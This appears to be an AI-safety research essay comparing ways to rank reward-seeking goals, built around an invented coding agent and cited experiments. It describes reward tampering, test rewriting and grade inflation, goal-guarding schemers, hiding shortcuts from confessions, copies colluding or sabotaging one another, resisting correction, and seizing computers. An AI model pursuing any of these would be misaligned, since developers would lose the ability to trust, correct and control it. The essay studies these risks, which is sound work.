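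The border between gaming and tampering is blurred. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Defining AI wireheading* with an AI whose task is to raise the air pressure. If it builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air, it has clearly taken over the measurement. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but it has raised the air pressure. The domes could also grow until they merged into one around the planet, with no obvious point at which the AI stopped manipulating a measurement. Armstrong's criterion is whether the agent manipulates a "narrow measurement channel", one much smaller than the thing it measures.

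A model can influence a live rater in more than one of these ways. A misleading summary gives the rater false inputs, while persuading the rater to prefer quick fixes to thorough ones changes the rule the rater judges by. Gao's list runs from the outside world towards the register, so its order resembles causal distance more than ease of influence. An agent with access to the test files might find it easier to alter a test than to mislead an attentive reader.

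### Fixed, changeable and hypothetical reward processes

Whether a model has anything to tamper with can also depend on which version of the reward process its goal is about. A goal about a retired reward model's score, for instance, is about what Carlsmith calls a fixed process. If the goal is instead about a changeable process, meaning whichever process will actually score the model, the model has a reason to predict changes to that process and perhaps to steer them.

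Carlsmith also distinguishes concrete reward processes, which physically run somewhere, from hypothetical ones. Suppose a model cares about what the raters of 2023 would have said about a fix written in 2024. Those raters will never read the fix, so the model has nobody to persuade and no stored score to alter. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in the envelope within the hour, the agent can write one itself. If they tell it to maximise the function that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what the person would have written.

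An agent with such a goal has nothing to tamper with, but it may still be able to exploit errors in the raters' judgment. If the raters of 2023 would have approved of a confident summary of a mediocre fix, the agent has as much reason as before to write one. It may also have reason to seek information about what they would have thought. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences. Carlsmith thinks that a goal about a hypothetical process might still encourage a model to seek power, for the usual instrumental reasons.

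A fixed goal can cause a different problem by giving an agent a reason to avoid correction, as Everitt and colleagues show with the rocks and diamonds example. Suppose that the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and that visiting the user corrects it. Two kinds of agent judge plans by their current reward function, so neither has an incentive to inflate the stored reward values. The first foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The second plans as if its later self will share its current aims, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

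Carlsmith expects goals about changeable processes to be more likely than goals about fixed ones. If the 2024 process differs from the 2023 process, training in 2024 will correct a model that still aims at the old one. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about whether a model wants the reward it will actually receive or the reward it would receive if the developers chose the episode for training. Wanting actual reward gives the model a reason to get its episodes chosen. If it gives up some reward to do this, training will tend to discourage that goal.

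### Counting the steps

Ability is easier to compare than incentive, because one can ask how much work each change would take. In the double-charging task, with invented numbers, an honest repair takes the agent 40 steps, while a shortcut that the reward model mistakes for good work takes 4. An attempt to persuade the live rater takes 5 steps and succeeds half of the time, so persuading the rater takes 10 steps on average. The agent can't write to the register, and the task specification is in an archive that nobody can edit.

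| Referent | How the agent could change it | Steps | Steps if the agent can write to the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Shortcut | 4 | 4 |
| Live rater's verdict | Persuasion | 10 on average | 10 on average |
| Working software | Honest repair | 40 | 40 |
| Reward register | Overwriting the number | Out of reach | 2 |
| Task specification | None | Impossible | Impossible |

From easiest to hardest for the model to influence, the referents are the score, the rater, the working software, the register and the specification. The table counts only direct changes. Because the score is part of the reward, the shortcut also raises the number in the register, but by at most one point out of thirteen.

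Working software is a special case because the only way to get it is to do the task. Strictly speaking, the agent can't manipulate it at all. The 40 steps are still a useful benchmark, since any referent that costs less offers the agent an alternative to honest work. The register and the specification are both beyond the agent's reach for now. The register ranks ahead because a mistake in the permissions could expose it, whereas no permission would let the agent rewrite the archived text. (A goal that the code should match that text is another matter, and here it would probably require the honest repair.)

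Suppose that someone makes that mistake, and the agent can overwrite the register in 2 steps. The register moves from fourth place to first, even though it still holds the same kind of number and is the same distance from the weight update. Manipulability therefore depends on the model and its situation as well as on the referent.

Other changes would reorder the list too. A more skilled agent might repair the fault in 3 steps, so honest work would take fewer steps than any of the alternatives in the original situation. Or the developers might add a check that catches the shortcut half of the time, forcing the agent to do the repair anyway. The shortcut would then take 4 + ½ × 40 = 24 steps on average, and the rater would become the easiest target. Someone outside the company could also add a route that isn't in the table by offering the model rewards.

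An agent may be able to influence something easily and still have no reason to do so. For example, an agent that wants customers to pay once has no use for the 4-step shortcut unless a high score helps to get its software installed. The table also doesn't show whether the agent knows about the shortcut, which won't affect its behavior if it never finds it.

### What happens when the costs change

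Researchers have trained models in settings where tampering is possible to see whether they do it. In 2024, Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites this result among the early experimental evidence. Later experiments have varied the rewards for honest work and for tampering.

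Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though no prompt encouraged them to. In roughly the first ten training steps they often did, but their own solutions failed the new tests. They then turned to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now so that any solution would pass, and this soon became the dominant strategy.

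Tampering seems to have returned because honest reward was scarce. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, went back to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and tampering resumed sooner when the limit was lower. The models had the same access to the tests throughout, so knowing their permissions would not have been enough to predict the difference. Wu and Tang gave the models this access to make tampering easy to study, and they note that withholding it is usually simpler in practice.

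Metoyer varied the penalty for tampering. A simple learning agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also earned reward by relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time, and it could tamper by taking one action that reset all of these needs at once. With no penalty for the reset, 1 of 20 training runs learned the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did.

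Metoyer's calculations show that, on the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by finishing the task than by relying on the free reset alone. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it used the reset, and some route to the goal always earned more than that. The best plan was to use the reset once or twice and then finish the task. The agents did badly even by the reward they were trained on, apparently because the easy reset kept them from learning anything better. An easy way to influence reward can therefore shape behaviour even where a perfectly rational agent would have little use for it.

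A model can influence the referent most easily when it awards its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) first prove a general result. Suppose one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and honest work produces at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that chooses honest work then gives up at least 1 − r on average each time, however much or little it values future reward. For example, if the best honest summary earns 0.2 on average, the agent loses at least 0.8.

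They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- Control: an external measure of accuracy sets the reward, and the model gives itself no grade.
- Honest: the model grades its own answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

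When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The most important comparison is with the honest condition, where the model also graded itself but its grades didn't set the reward. In summarisation, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.55 in that condition and by about 0.92 when grades set the reward. So much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for roughly the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer, self-grading for reward produced inflation of only about 0.20.

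These results show that a model will learn to use a channel that takes almost no effort to use, but not that reward was the model's goal. Training would strengthen a habit of writing high grades whether or not anything in the model represented what the grades were for. The easy reward also didn't always displace the task. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still got about 75% of the answers right.

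Separating grades from reward removed the incentive that Africa and Ting had set up, but they doubt this would be enough for a model that understands its situation better. People may read a model's assessment of its own work when deciding whether to trust or deploy the model, so a model that cared about those decisions would have a reason to inflate its grades even if the training software ignored them.

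## Ranking by whether the goal ends with the episode

The third way to order goals is by whether they end with the episode or extend past it. The goal of getting a high reward on the current task ends with the episode, while the goal of being deployed, which a model might pursue by inflating its grades, extends past it. This sorts goals into two groups, with no order within either. The line between the groups depends on when the episode ends, and developers can't settle that just by choosing a unit and calling it an episode.

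### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which developers give reward. The incentivised episode is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Nothing that happens after it can affect the weight updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update responded to anything later, and it may be much shorter. An episode-bounded goal gives no weight to anything after the incentivised episode.

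Training can still produce a model whose goal extends beyond the episode. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might come to want coins only in those ten minutes or coins for all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to people who care about the world in a trillion years, although evolution has had only a few billion years to select anyone.

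The two kinds of episode often coincide, because developers tend to choose a unit after which the environment resets. They can differ in language models, where a developer might call the prediction of a single word an episode. The standard architecture, the transformer, reuses its work on one word when it predicts the words that follow, so training also strengthens computation that helps only with later words.

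### An agent that plays against its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that the choice of training algorithm can move the boundary of the incentivised episode. Their simple agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In every round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and on the one it made in the round before:

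| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round and reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers treated each round as an episode and set the learning algorithm to ignore all reward after the current round. If the round is also the incentivised episode, the agent should learn to defect.

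Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them, almost always defected. Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the agent chose last time, and the update never credits an action for improving the agent's position in the next round.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The rewards stayed the same, and each agent still learned from the current round alone. Yet agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short. Agents that had recently cooperated were collecting better rewards when scores were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

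Cooperation appeared even when the copying happened after every round, so counting reward over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Suppose everyone cooperates and one agent switches to defecting. It earns ½, more than anyone else, and the copying step duplicates it. But in the next round its earlier defection lowers its reward, and it falls behind the cooperators. Its copy soon falls behind too, so defection doesn't take over.

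Another common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to cooperate without any copying. It keeps an average of the reward each action has earned. Because an agent usually repeats its last choice, cooperation mostly earned the 0 that follows cooperation, and defection mostly earned the −½ that follows defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. But all 30 runs started with a poor result from defecting already in memory and a first round that treated the agent as having just cooperated. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

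Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so another agent benefits from its cooperation. Cooperation then fell to about its original level in most settings, but it still made up as much as 20% of choices with ten agents and copying after every round. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster.

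These agents were far too simple to want anything in the sense that matters for a language model. But the experiment means that developers can't work out the incentivised episode from the rewards alone, because anything else that selects among models may lengthen it. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour agents that did so. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the most successful one add another layer of selection, but Carlsmith expects such layers to be much weaker than the weight updates.

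### Actions that share a reward

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, written for Redwood Research, defines an episode by actions instead of time, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. All the commands that the shop's coding agent runs during the double-charging task belong to one episode because they share a single reward.

Suppose the agent must then write a confession describing any shortcuts it took, and a separate reward depends only on how honest the confession is. The confession is a new episode, even if it comes a second after the last command in the same transcript. While writing it, an agent that cares only about reward on the current episode loses no reward by admitting that it rewrote a test. Several transcripts can also form one episode if a shared reward depends on the work in all of them.

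Carlsmith's definition concerns how far ahead a reward-seeker would look, and Mallen's concerns which other actions it would treat as serving its goal. Mallen's definition predicts more in the confession case. The task and the confession are next to each other in time, but an agent with an episode-bounded goal has no reason to protect the reward for one while it works on the other.

### The return on one action

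An agent's concern could be narrower than an episode. In basic policy-gradient training, the update strengthens an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which leaves only the current reward. Redwood Research calls an agent that cares only about Gₜ a return-on-the-action seeker.

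Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, the return on every action is then equal to that reward, and nobody could distinguish an agent that wants one from an agent that wants the other. The two can differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent gets a reward at each of three checkpoints and that γ is 0.5. Its first action can be to start on a quick patch or to investigate the fault:

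| First action | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Total | Return on the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 0 + 0.25 = 4.25 |
| Investigation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 + 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

An agent that wants the highest total reward investigates, while one that wants the highest return on its first action writes the patch. Redwood Research points out that "reward on the episode" has no settled meaning when there are several rewards, so using the total is a choice.

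The two agents would also treat past rewards differently. At the third checkpoint, r₁ is no longer part of the return on the current action. An agent that wanted a high total would still have a reason to raise the stored value of r₁ if it found a way to, but an agent that wanted a high return on its current action would not.

An agent's actions can have different returns without working against one another. With the discounting in this formula, the best plan at one step remains the best plan at the next. Conflicts can arise when training credits different actions by different standards. For example, the software might cap how much any one action's probability can change. An overseer might also add a separate approval score to each action to make the agent more short-sighted.

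Redwood Research takes only limited comfort from this narrow kind of selfishness, even though taking over a company's computers in one action would be almost impossible. The agent could use an early action to help it gain control of the reward later, and then reward that early action in return. It might have no strictly selfish reason to do so, but it would lose so little that even a slight regard for its other actions could be enough.

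### A lasting referent and a lasting goal

Saying that a goal "persists beyond the episode" can mean that the thing it is about still exists afterwards, or that the goal still covers what happens to that thing. Either can be true without the other. The next attempt soon overwrites the number in the reward register, but a model's goal could be for the register to hold high numbers forever. The live rater will be around for decades after reading a fix, but a model's goal of getting approval for that fix may not extend to anything that happens in those decades.

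Each of the five referents can belong to a goal of either kind:

| Referent | After the episode | Goal that ends with the episode | Goal that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward register | The next number overwrites the old one | A high number for this attempt | High numbers for all time |
| Reward-model score | The developers retrain the model | A high score for this fix | High scores for every future fix |
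| Live rater's verdict | The rater lives on and may reconsider | Approval on reading the fix | The rater's lasting good opinion |
| Task specification | The text stays in the archive | Code that matches it on submission | Code that still matches after years of edits |
| Working software | Customers keep using it | A checkout that works by the end of the task | A checkout that works for ever |

We therefore can't predict how far ahead a model will plan from its referent alone. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is that nobody ever edits the stored number for its episode. The number is close to reinforcement and the work that earned it took an hour, but the model would have an incentive to gain power and hold it indefinitely. A model whose goal of a working checkout ends when it submits the code has no such incentive.

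A goal can also end with the episode without having an explicit time limit. If a model's goal is to give an honest answer, whatever that answer leads to, then nothing that happens later affects whether it meets the goal. Influence-seeking is harder to combine with a goal that ends with the episode, because an influence-seeker's goal has to extend past the training episode, though perhaps only to the end of deployment.

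### Do goals come with time limits?

One reason to expect long-range goals is that a time limit is an extra condition on a goal. A model that learns to solve the maths problems it receives may simply want them solved. Training that allows five minutes per problem doesn't necessarily make the model stop caring after five minutes. Carlsmith notes that people who discount the future often do so because it is uncertain or beyond their control, and would otherwise care about it as much as the present.

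The opposing argument is that training gives a model no direct reason to care about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever caring costs reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward for the solution. Redwood Research similarly expects many fitness-seekers to be indifferent to what happens years later, because only fairly immediate consequences affected how well they did in training.

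Developers can strengthen this penalty by offering the coin-collecting model a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode, and training against the second option. This should work while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model that wants coins for all time might take the coins now to keep training from changing its goal, and the test would no longer reveal or correct that goal.

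A model may also not measure time as its developers do. During training it might learn to finish within 100 clicks, or within a certain number of steps in a simulation. Time can pass without adding a step, as when training pauses for a weekend or a user takes a day to reply. When the model later works in the real world, it is unclear how a limit of 100 clicks translates into hours. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, since a goal that stays inside the episode must fit within a particular stretch of calendar time.

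Longer episodes may also make a model more likely to develop a goal that extends beyond the episode, even though month-long episodes give it no more direct reason to care about distant galaxies than five-minute ones do. Carlsmith tentatively argues that the model would get more practice at thinking about remote consequences, and would have habits and knowledge that a long-range goal could use.

Developers may also want the AI to have the long-range goal, as with the research AI they reward for each promising step. If that AI comes to care about the assessment of each step instead of the eventual result, it may be of little use on work whose results take longer to appear. Mallen raises this difficulty for forecasting, where a model that only wants to do well on what people can check soon has little reason to take care with questions about the distant future.

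### Reward for this episode or for every copy

In March 2026, Mallen and a co-author compared two kinds of model that want reward. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce its current actions, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger group that it regards as itself, such as every copy of the model that runs on the same weights.

What a model learns before reinforcement learning may favour the wider version. The text it learns from usually treats an AI as one entity with one name, and developers often train the model to have a consistent character. When such a model first starts to seek reward, it may take "my reward" to include the reward all its copies receive. Mallen and a co-author cite one piece of weak evidence. Researchers asked a model that they had made prone to reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts) to write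 instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, although nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. Ordinary training might not produce such a model.

Reinforcement learning can push towards the narrower version if episodes affect one another. In the confession case, a beyond-episode reward-seeker might conceal that it rewrote a test, so that developers don't close the loophole for later copies. Concealment lowers its reward on the confession, so training weakens the motive. Similarly, when several copies share a codebase and each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help another scores lower. A model may also lose reward if it tries to tamper with the evaluator on behalf of later episodes, because the attempt takes effort and a monitor might catch it.

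This pressure is weak when each episode runs in isolation, as seems to be usual in current training. Mallen and a co-author expect it to grow as developers train copies of a model together. Until then, a beyond-episode reward-seeker might survive training without having to hide anything.

Under training pressure, a model could change its goal, or keep the goal and change its behaviour. The second response is goal-guarding, the usual strategy of a schemer, and here it means temporarily not helping other episodes. This seems harder for a schemer that wants reward than for other kinds. On-episode and beyond-episode reward are so alike that a small weight update, perhaps only to what the model regards as itself, could turn one goal into the other. A beyond-episode reward-seeker is also constantly tempted to act on its goal, because covering for another copy is easy and the benefit is immediate.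 Each time it does so, training has another chance to weaken the goal. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, knows it can't get many during a coding task, so it has no reason to take risks. Some beyond-episode reward-seekers might also care only about the next few days, in which case they have no reason to protect their goal from changes that matter later.

On the other hand, a reward-seeker already pays attention to how developers oversee it, so it has much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires. Developers' tests may also favour goal-guarding, since an on-episode reward-seeker has little reason to hide its goal during them.

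Deployment could then turn a short-range goal into a long-range one. A slight shift from caring about on-episode reward towards beyond-episode reward makes almost no difference to how a model handles its current task, so the model has little reason to resist it. Notes that one copy leaves for another could encourage the shift, and copies do find ways to communicate. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a hack through an unsanctioned message board. An influence-seeker might drift because, once it has secured its place in deployment and can't gain much more there, any small interest it has in later influence matters relatively more. Continued training during deployment might counteract drift, if the episodes interact and the training rewards each one separately.

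Mallen's co-author, who did most of the writing, tentatively gives these probabilities for reward-seekers in the near future:

- 55% that they seek reward on the episode
- 25% that they seek reward beyond it and guard their goal
- 20% that they seek reward beyond it and don't guard their goal

The estimate for on-episode reward-seeking rests on the expectations that near-future models won't be very good at goal-guarding, that their idea of themselves is easy to change, and that some training episodes will interact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with a single running copy. Nobody has yet measured how prominent each idea of self is after early training, or how often a penalty changes a model's strategy but not its goal, and either result could change the estimates a lot. The probabilities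 also assume that the model seeks reward, so the 25% here is not comparable to Carlsmith's 25% for scheming.

Mallen and a co-author describe beyond-episode reward-seekers as essentially schemers, because copies that all want reward for one another have the same reasons as a schemer's copies to cooperate and avoid detection. Carlsmith's definition is a little stricter. A model that wants to maximise its reward over all time is not a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but it is a schemer only if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Goal-guarding models clearly meet this condition. The others have similar ambitions but don't wait to pursue them, and developers have a better chance of noticing them during training.

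### When the episode is long

How much an episode-bounded goal limits a model's plans depends on how long the episode is. If no AI could take over for at least six months, a reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that would have no reason to work towards a takeover. Carlsmith stresses that this is less reassuring as episodes get longer.

Redwood Research contrasts an AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment with one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode. The first is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone before its reward arrives, but the second might be able to get a high reward by taking over. If the shop's agent maintained the checkout for a year and believed that one reward at the end would cover all its work, it would have reason to collect resources, prevent anyone from shutting it down, and secure control over whatever computed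 the reward. A schemer would have the same reasons, so the two might be hard to tell apart for most of that year. The agent's incentives depend heavily on how long it thinks the episode is, which may differ from what the developers intended.

Rewards that arrive late can also lengthen an episode. Carlsmith warns developers against editing the rewards for old episodes, because doing so may inadvertently train models to care about whether anyone will change their rewards later. Mallen has asked whether outsiders could influence reward-seekers by reinforcing their actions long afterwards. Redwood Research describes a speculative case in which a model expects a future AI to take over and then reward everyone who helped. The model wants reward only for what it is doing now but doesn't mind waiting years for it, and Redwood Research classes it as a schemer.

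## Where the three rankings agree and disagree

The picture of a single line from reward itself to the real world assumes that whatever lies near the reward end is close to reinforcement, easy for the model to influence, and soon over. If that were right, the three rankings would put the five referents in the same order. For the shop's coding agent they don't:

| Referent | Causal distance (nearest first) | Influence (easiest first) | Persistence (shortest-lived first) |
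|---|---|---|---|
| Reward register | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reward-model score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Live rater's verdict | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Task specification | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Working software | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These ranks illustrate the orderings for one invented agent and don't come from an experiment. The influence column follows the step counts for an agent that can't write to the register. Ranking all five referents in each of the other two columns required a decision.

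In the distance column, the score comes before the rater's verdict because the verdict reaches the weight update only through later scores. The specification and the working software are off the causal path, so strictly speaking they have no distance from reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an extreme example of this kind of failure, in which the number four and the colour blue can't be compared for tastiness because neither has a taste. I still put the specification fourth because the tests and the reward model check some of its requirements before the update, while customers use the checkout afterwards.

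Whether a goal ends with the episode is a yes-or-no question, so the persistence column instead ranks referents by how long each stays current. This is different from how far ahead a goal about the referent reaches. The number in the register lasts until the next attempt overwrites it. The score holds until the developers retrain the reward model, and the request holds until the shop asks for something different, perhaps next year. A rater may keep an opinion for decades, and the consequences of charging people correctly have no fixed end.

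### Measuring the agreement

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and rankings that agree on exactly half of the pairs have 0. The five referents make ten pairs, and distance and influence order four of those pairs differently. The register comes before the score, the rater's verdict and the software in the distance ranking but after all three in the influence ranking, and the specification and the software also swap order. The two rankings agree on the other six pairs, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

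The last column of the next table gives tau for an agent that can overwrite the register in 2 steps. That ability moves the register to first place for influence but doesn't change the other two rankings.

| Rankings compared | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs | τ | τ with register access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and influence | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Distance and persistence | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
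| Influence and persistence | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |

All three rankings agree on 5 of the 10 pairs without register access and on 8 with it. The two remaining disagreements both involve the specification, which nobody can edit.

The specification's rank under persistence is the least certain. If the shop kept the same request in force for longer than the rater's opinion lasted, the rater's verdict and the specification would swap places, and persistence would match distance exactly. If we counted the archived text, which may outlast everything else, the specification would come last. With either change, the three rankings would agree on 6 pairs instead of 5, so the result doesn't depend much on this choice.

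Access to the register matters more. A single line looks roughly right if we assume that the agent can change anything in its training set-up, and much of the theory of reward tampering is about such agents. That assumption is false for the shop's agent, which works in an isolated environment, but it could become more realistic. Redwood Research expects that AI companies may train AIs on their real work while the AIs maintain the companies' code, including the code that trains them. It might then be hard to stop a capable AI from subtly tampering with its own weights.

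### The register and the live rater

Suppose one agent wants a high number in the register and another wants the live rater to approve of its fix. As long as the register is closed, the first agent can get a high number only by passing the tests, including the faulty one, and scoring well with the reward model, while the second can try to win approval with a flattering summary.

Now suppose a bug makes the register writable. Redwood Research expects an agent of the first kind to overwrite the number even if its tests fail and the log shows a low reward. The second agent has no use for the bug, because changing a number in memory doesn't improve the rater's opinion. A permission setting can therefore affect which agent does less honest work, even though neither agent's goal has changed.

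How long the goal lasts also matters. An agent that wanted the number for this attempt has nothing left to protect once the update has used it. But an agent that wants the rater's lasting good opinion has a reason to keep hiding its mistakes, because the rater can always find out later that the summary was misleading. Redwood Research lists a similar motivation, an AI that wants above all for its work to look good and for developers never to notice anything they would want to fix. It regards this as a natural way for misalignment to be hard to notice even when the AI isn't scheming. An ordering that ties concealment to distant goals such as long-run power would misplace this motivation, because its goal is about the opinion of the people who oversee the training.

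### Reward now and reward for ever

An agent can want a high number in the register for this attempt, or high numbers for every copy of itself for all time. Both goals have the same referent, but the second is much more dangerous because copies that want reward for one another have reason to cooperate, as a schemer's copies do. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Mallen and a co-author add that such copies might be harder to satisfy with anything the developers were willing to give them.

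A defender of the single line could answer that reward for this attempt and "reward for ever" are different referents. The reward for this attempt is a cause of the coming weight update, while the rewards that later copies receive are partly effects of it, so "reward for ever" belongs further downstream. I think that is a fair description, but it keeps the single line by making the time horizon part of the referent. Someone who knew only that an agent wanted "reward" still couldn't place that agent on the line.

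The difference between the two goals may also not last. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* speculates that an AI with the narrow goal might reflect on it and move to the wide one, either because it finds the boundary between episodes arbitrary or because it comes to empathise with its other episodes.

Redwood Research describes a zero-sum reward-seeker, which wants its reward to be high compared with what other attempts at the same task receive. Training that compares each attempt with its group's average could strengthen this motive. In the earlier example of four attempts with rewards of 7.2, 9.8, 9.4 and 5.6, the best attempt has a weighting of +1.8. If it could sabotage the second-best attempt, cutting that reward from 9.4 to 5.4, the average would fall from 8.0 to 7.0 and its own weighting would rise to +2.8. Such an agent would sabotage its copies, but Redwood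 Research thinks it might also be less likely to collude with them. It has the same place on the line as an ordinary reward-seeker.

### Software that passes today and software that lasts

"Working software" is similarly ambiguous, but here the developers may want the long-range version. Suppose the agent can fix the double charge with a quick patch that relies on a feature the payment company will withdraw in three years. Both the patch and a sturdier repair pass all the tests today. An agent whose goal is a checkout that works when it submits the code has no reason of its own to prefer the sturdier repair. An agent that wants the checkout to work in ten years does, but it also has a reason to stop later engineers from undoing its work.

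The checkout's effects in ten years are off the causal path, but training may still favour a goal about them. In *Two concepts of an episode*, Carlsmith gives an example much like the research AI that earns reward for each promising step. A company rewards a model in the short term for actions that look likely to increase long-term profit. If people judge those actions well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be to pursue long-term profit itself.

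Carlsmith accepts that it is then natural to describe training as directly pressing the model towards the long-term goal, but still classes that goal as one that reaches beyond the episode. So a goal can come last by distance and by persistence and still be among those that training favours most, and in this case it need not be unwelcome.

### The best case for a single line

The single line has a basis in the fact that effects come after causes. A goal about something that causes a weight update can end with the episode, but a goal about something the update causes will usually reach past it, because those effects happen later. Among goals downstream of reinforcement, causal distance and persistence therefore tend to give the same order. For example, Redwood Research expects influence-seekers to care about influence up to the next round of selection or the end of deployment. Caring about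 influence decades from now would be more typical of a schemer, whose goal is both further along the causal chain and further in the future.

Among goals downstream of reinforcement, those further downstream usually concern things that happen later and are harder for the model to influence. A coding agent can affect whether training reinforces its present behaviour, but during a coding task it can do little about who holds power in thirty years. Redwood Research's claim that goals further downstream are more dangerous is also most plausible for these goals. Its comparison adds that, among fitness-seekers, goals further downstream can arise in more ways, from developers' tests as well as from reward.

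However, the argument from timing covers only some cases. In the shop's training set-up, none of the five referents is downstream of reinforcement. A goal about something upstream can end with the episode, but the order of events doesn't require it to, so an agent can want a high number in the register for all time.

Goals at the same point downstream can also differ in how safely developers can satisfy them. Redwood Research imagines an influence-seeker that would be content to review code alongside other AIs. Developers could give it that role at little risk, and perhaps get it to reveal its goal in return. They couldn't safely satisfy an influence-seeker that insisted on the most important work.

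A model may also have several goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites an experimental model from Anthropic that cared about exploiting its reward when it wrote code and behaved well in ordinary conversation. It also cites Claude 3 Opus, which occasionally schemed for animal welfare in some settings and for its own long-run harmlessness in others, though Mallen and Shlegeris add that it may have cared about both values in both settings. A developer could place each of these goals on the line separately, but it's unclear where the model as a whole would go.

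### Ranking by expected harm

Someone who wants a single ordering could set aside all three rankings and rank goals by expected harm, which is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over the possible outcomes. This gives each goal one number, so any two goals can be compared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad fix costs the shop 20 and that an AI seizing the company's computers costs 10,000. An agent that wants a high register number for this attempt hands in a bad fix 10% of the time when the register is closed and 80% of the time when it can overwrite the number. An agent that wants the rater's approval of this fix hands in a bad one 30% of the time, and an agent that wants a checkout that works forever does so 5% of the time.

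Seizing the computers takes weeks, so an agent that cares only about a one-hour task has no reason to try. Once it is capable enough, the agent that wants a lasting checkout has a 1% chance of doing so. If the episode lasts a year, the agent that wants a high register number also has a 1% chance, and the one that wants approval has a 0.5% chance.

| Goal | Register closed | Register open | Register open, agent able to seize the computers | The same, with a year-long episode |
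|---|---|---|---|---|
| High register number for this attempt | 2 | 16 | 16 | 116 |
| Rater's approval of this fix | 6 | 6 | 6 | 56 |
| Checkout that works for ever | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 |

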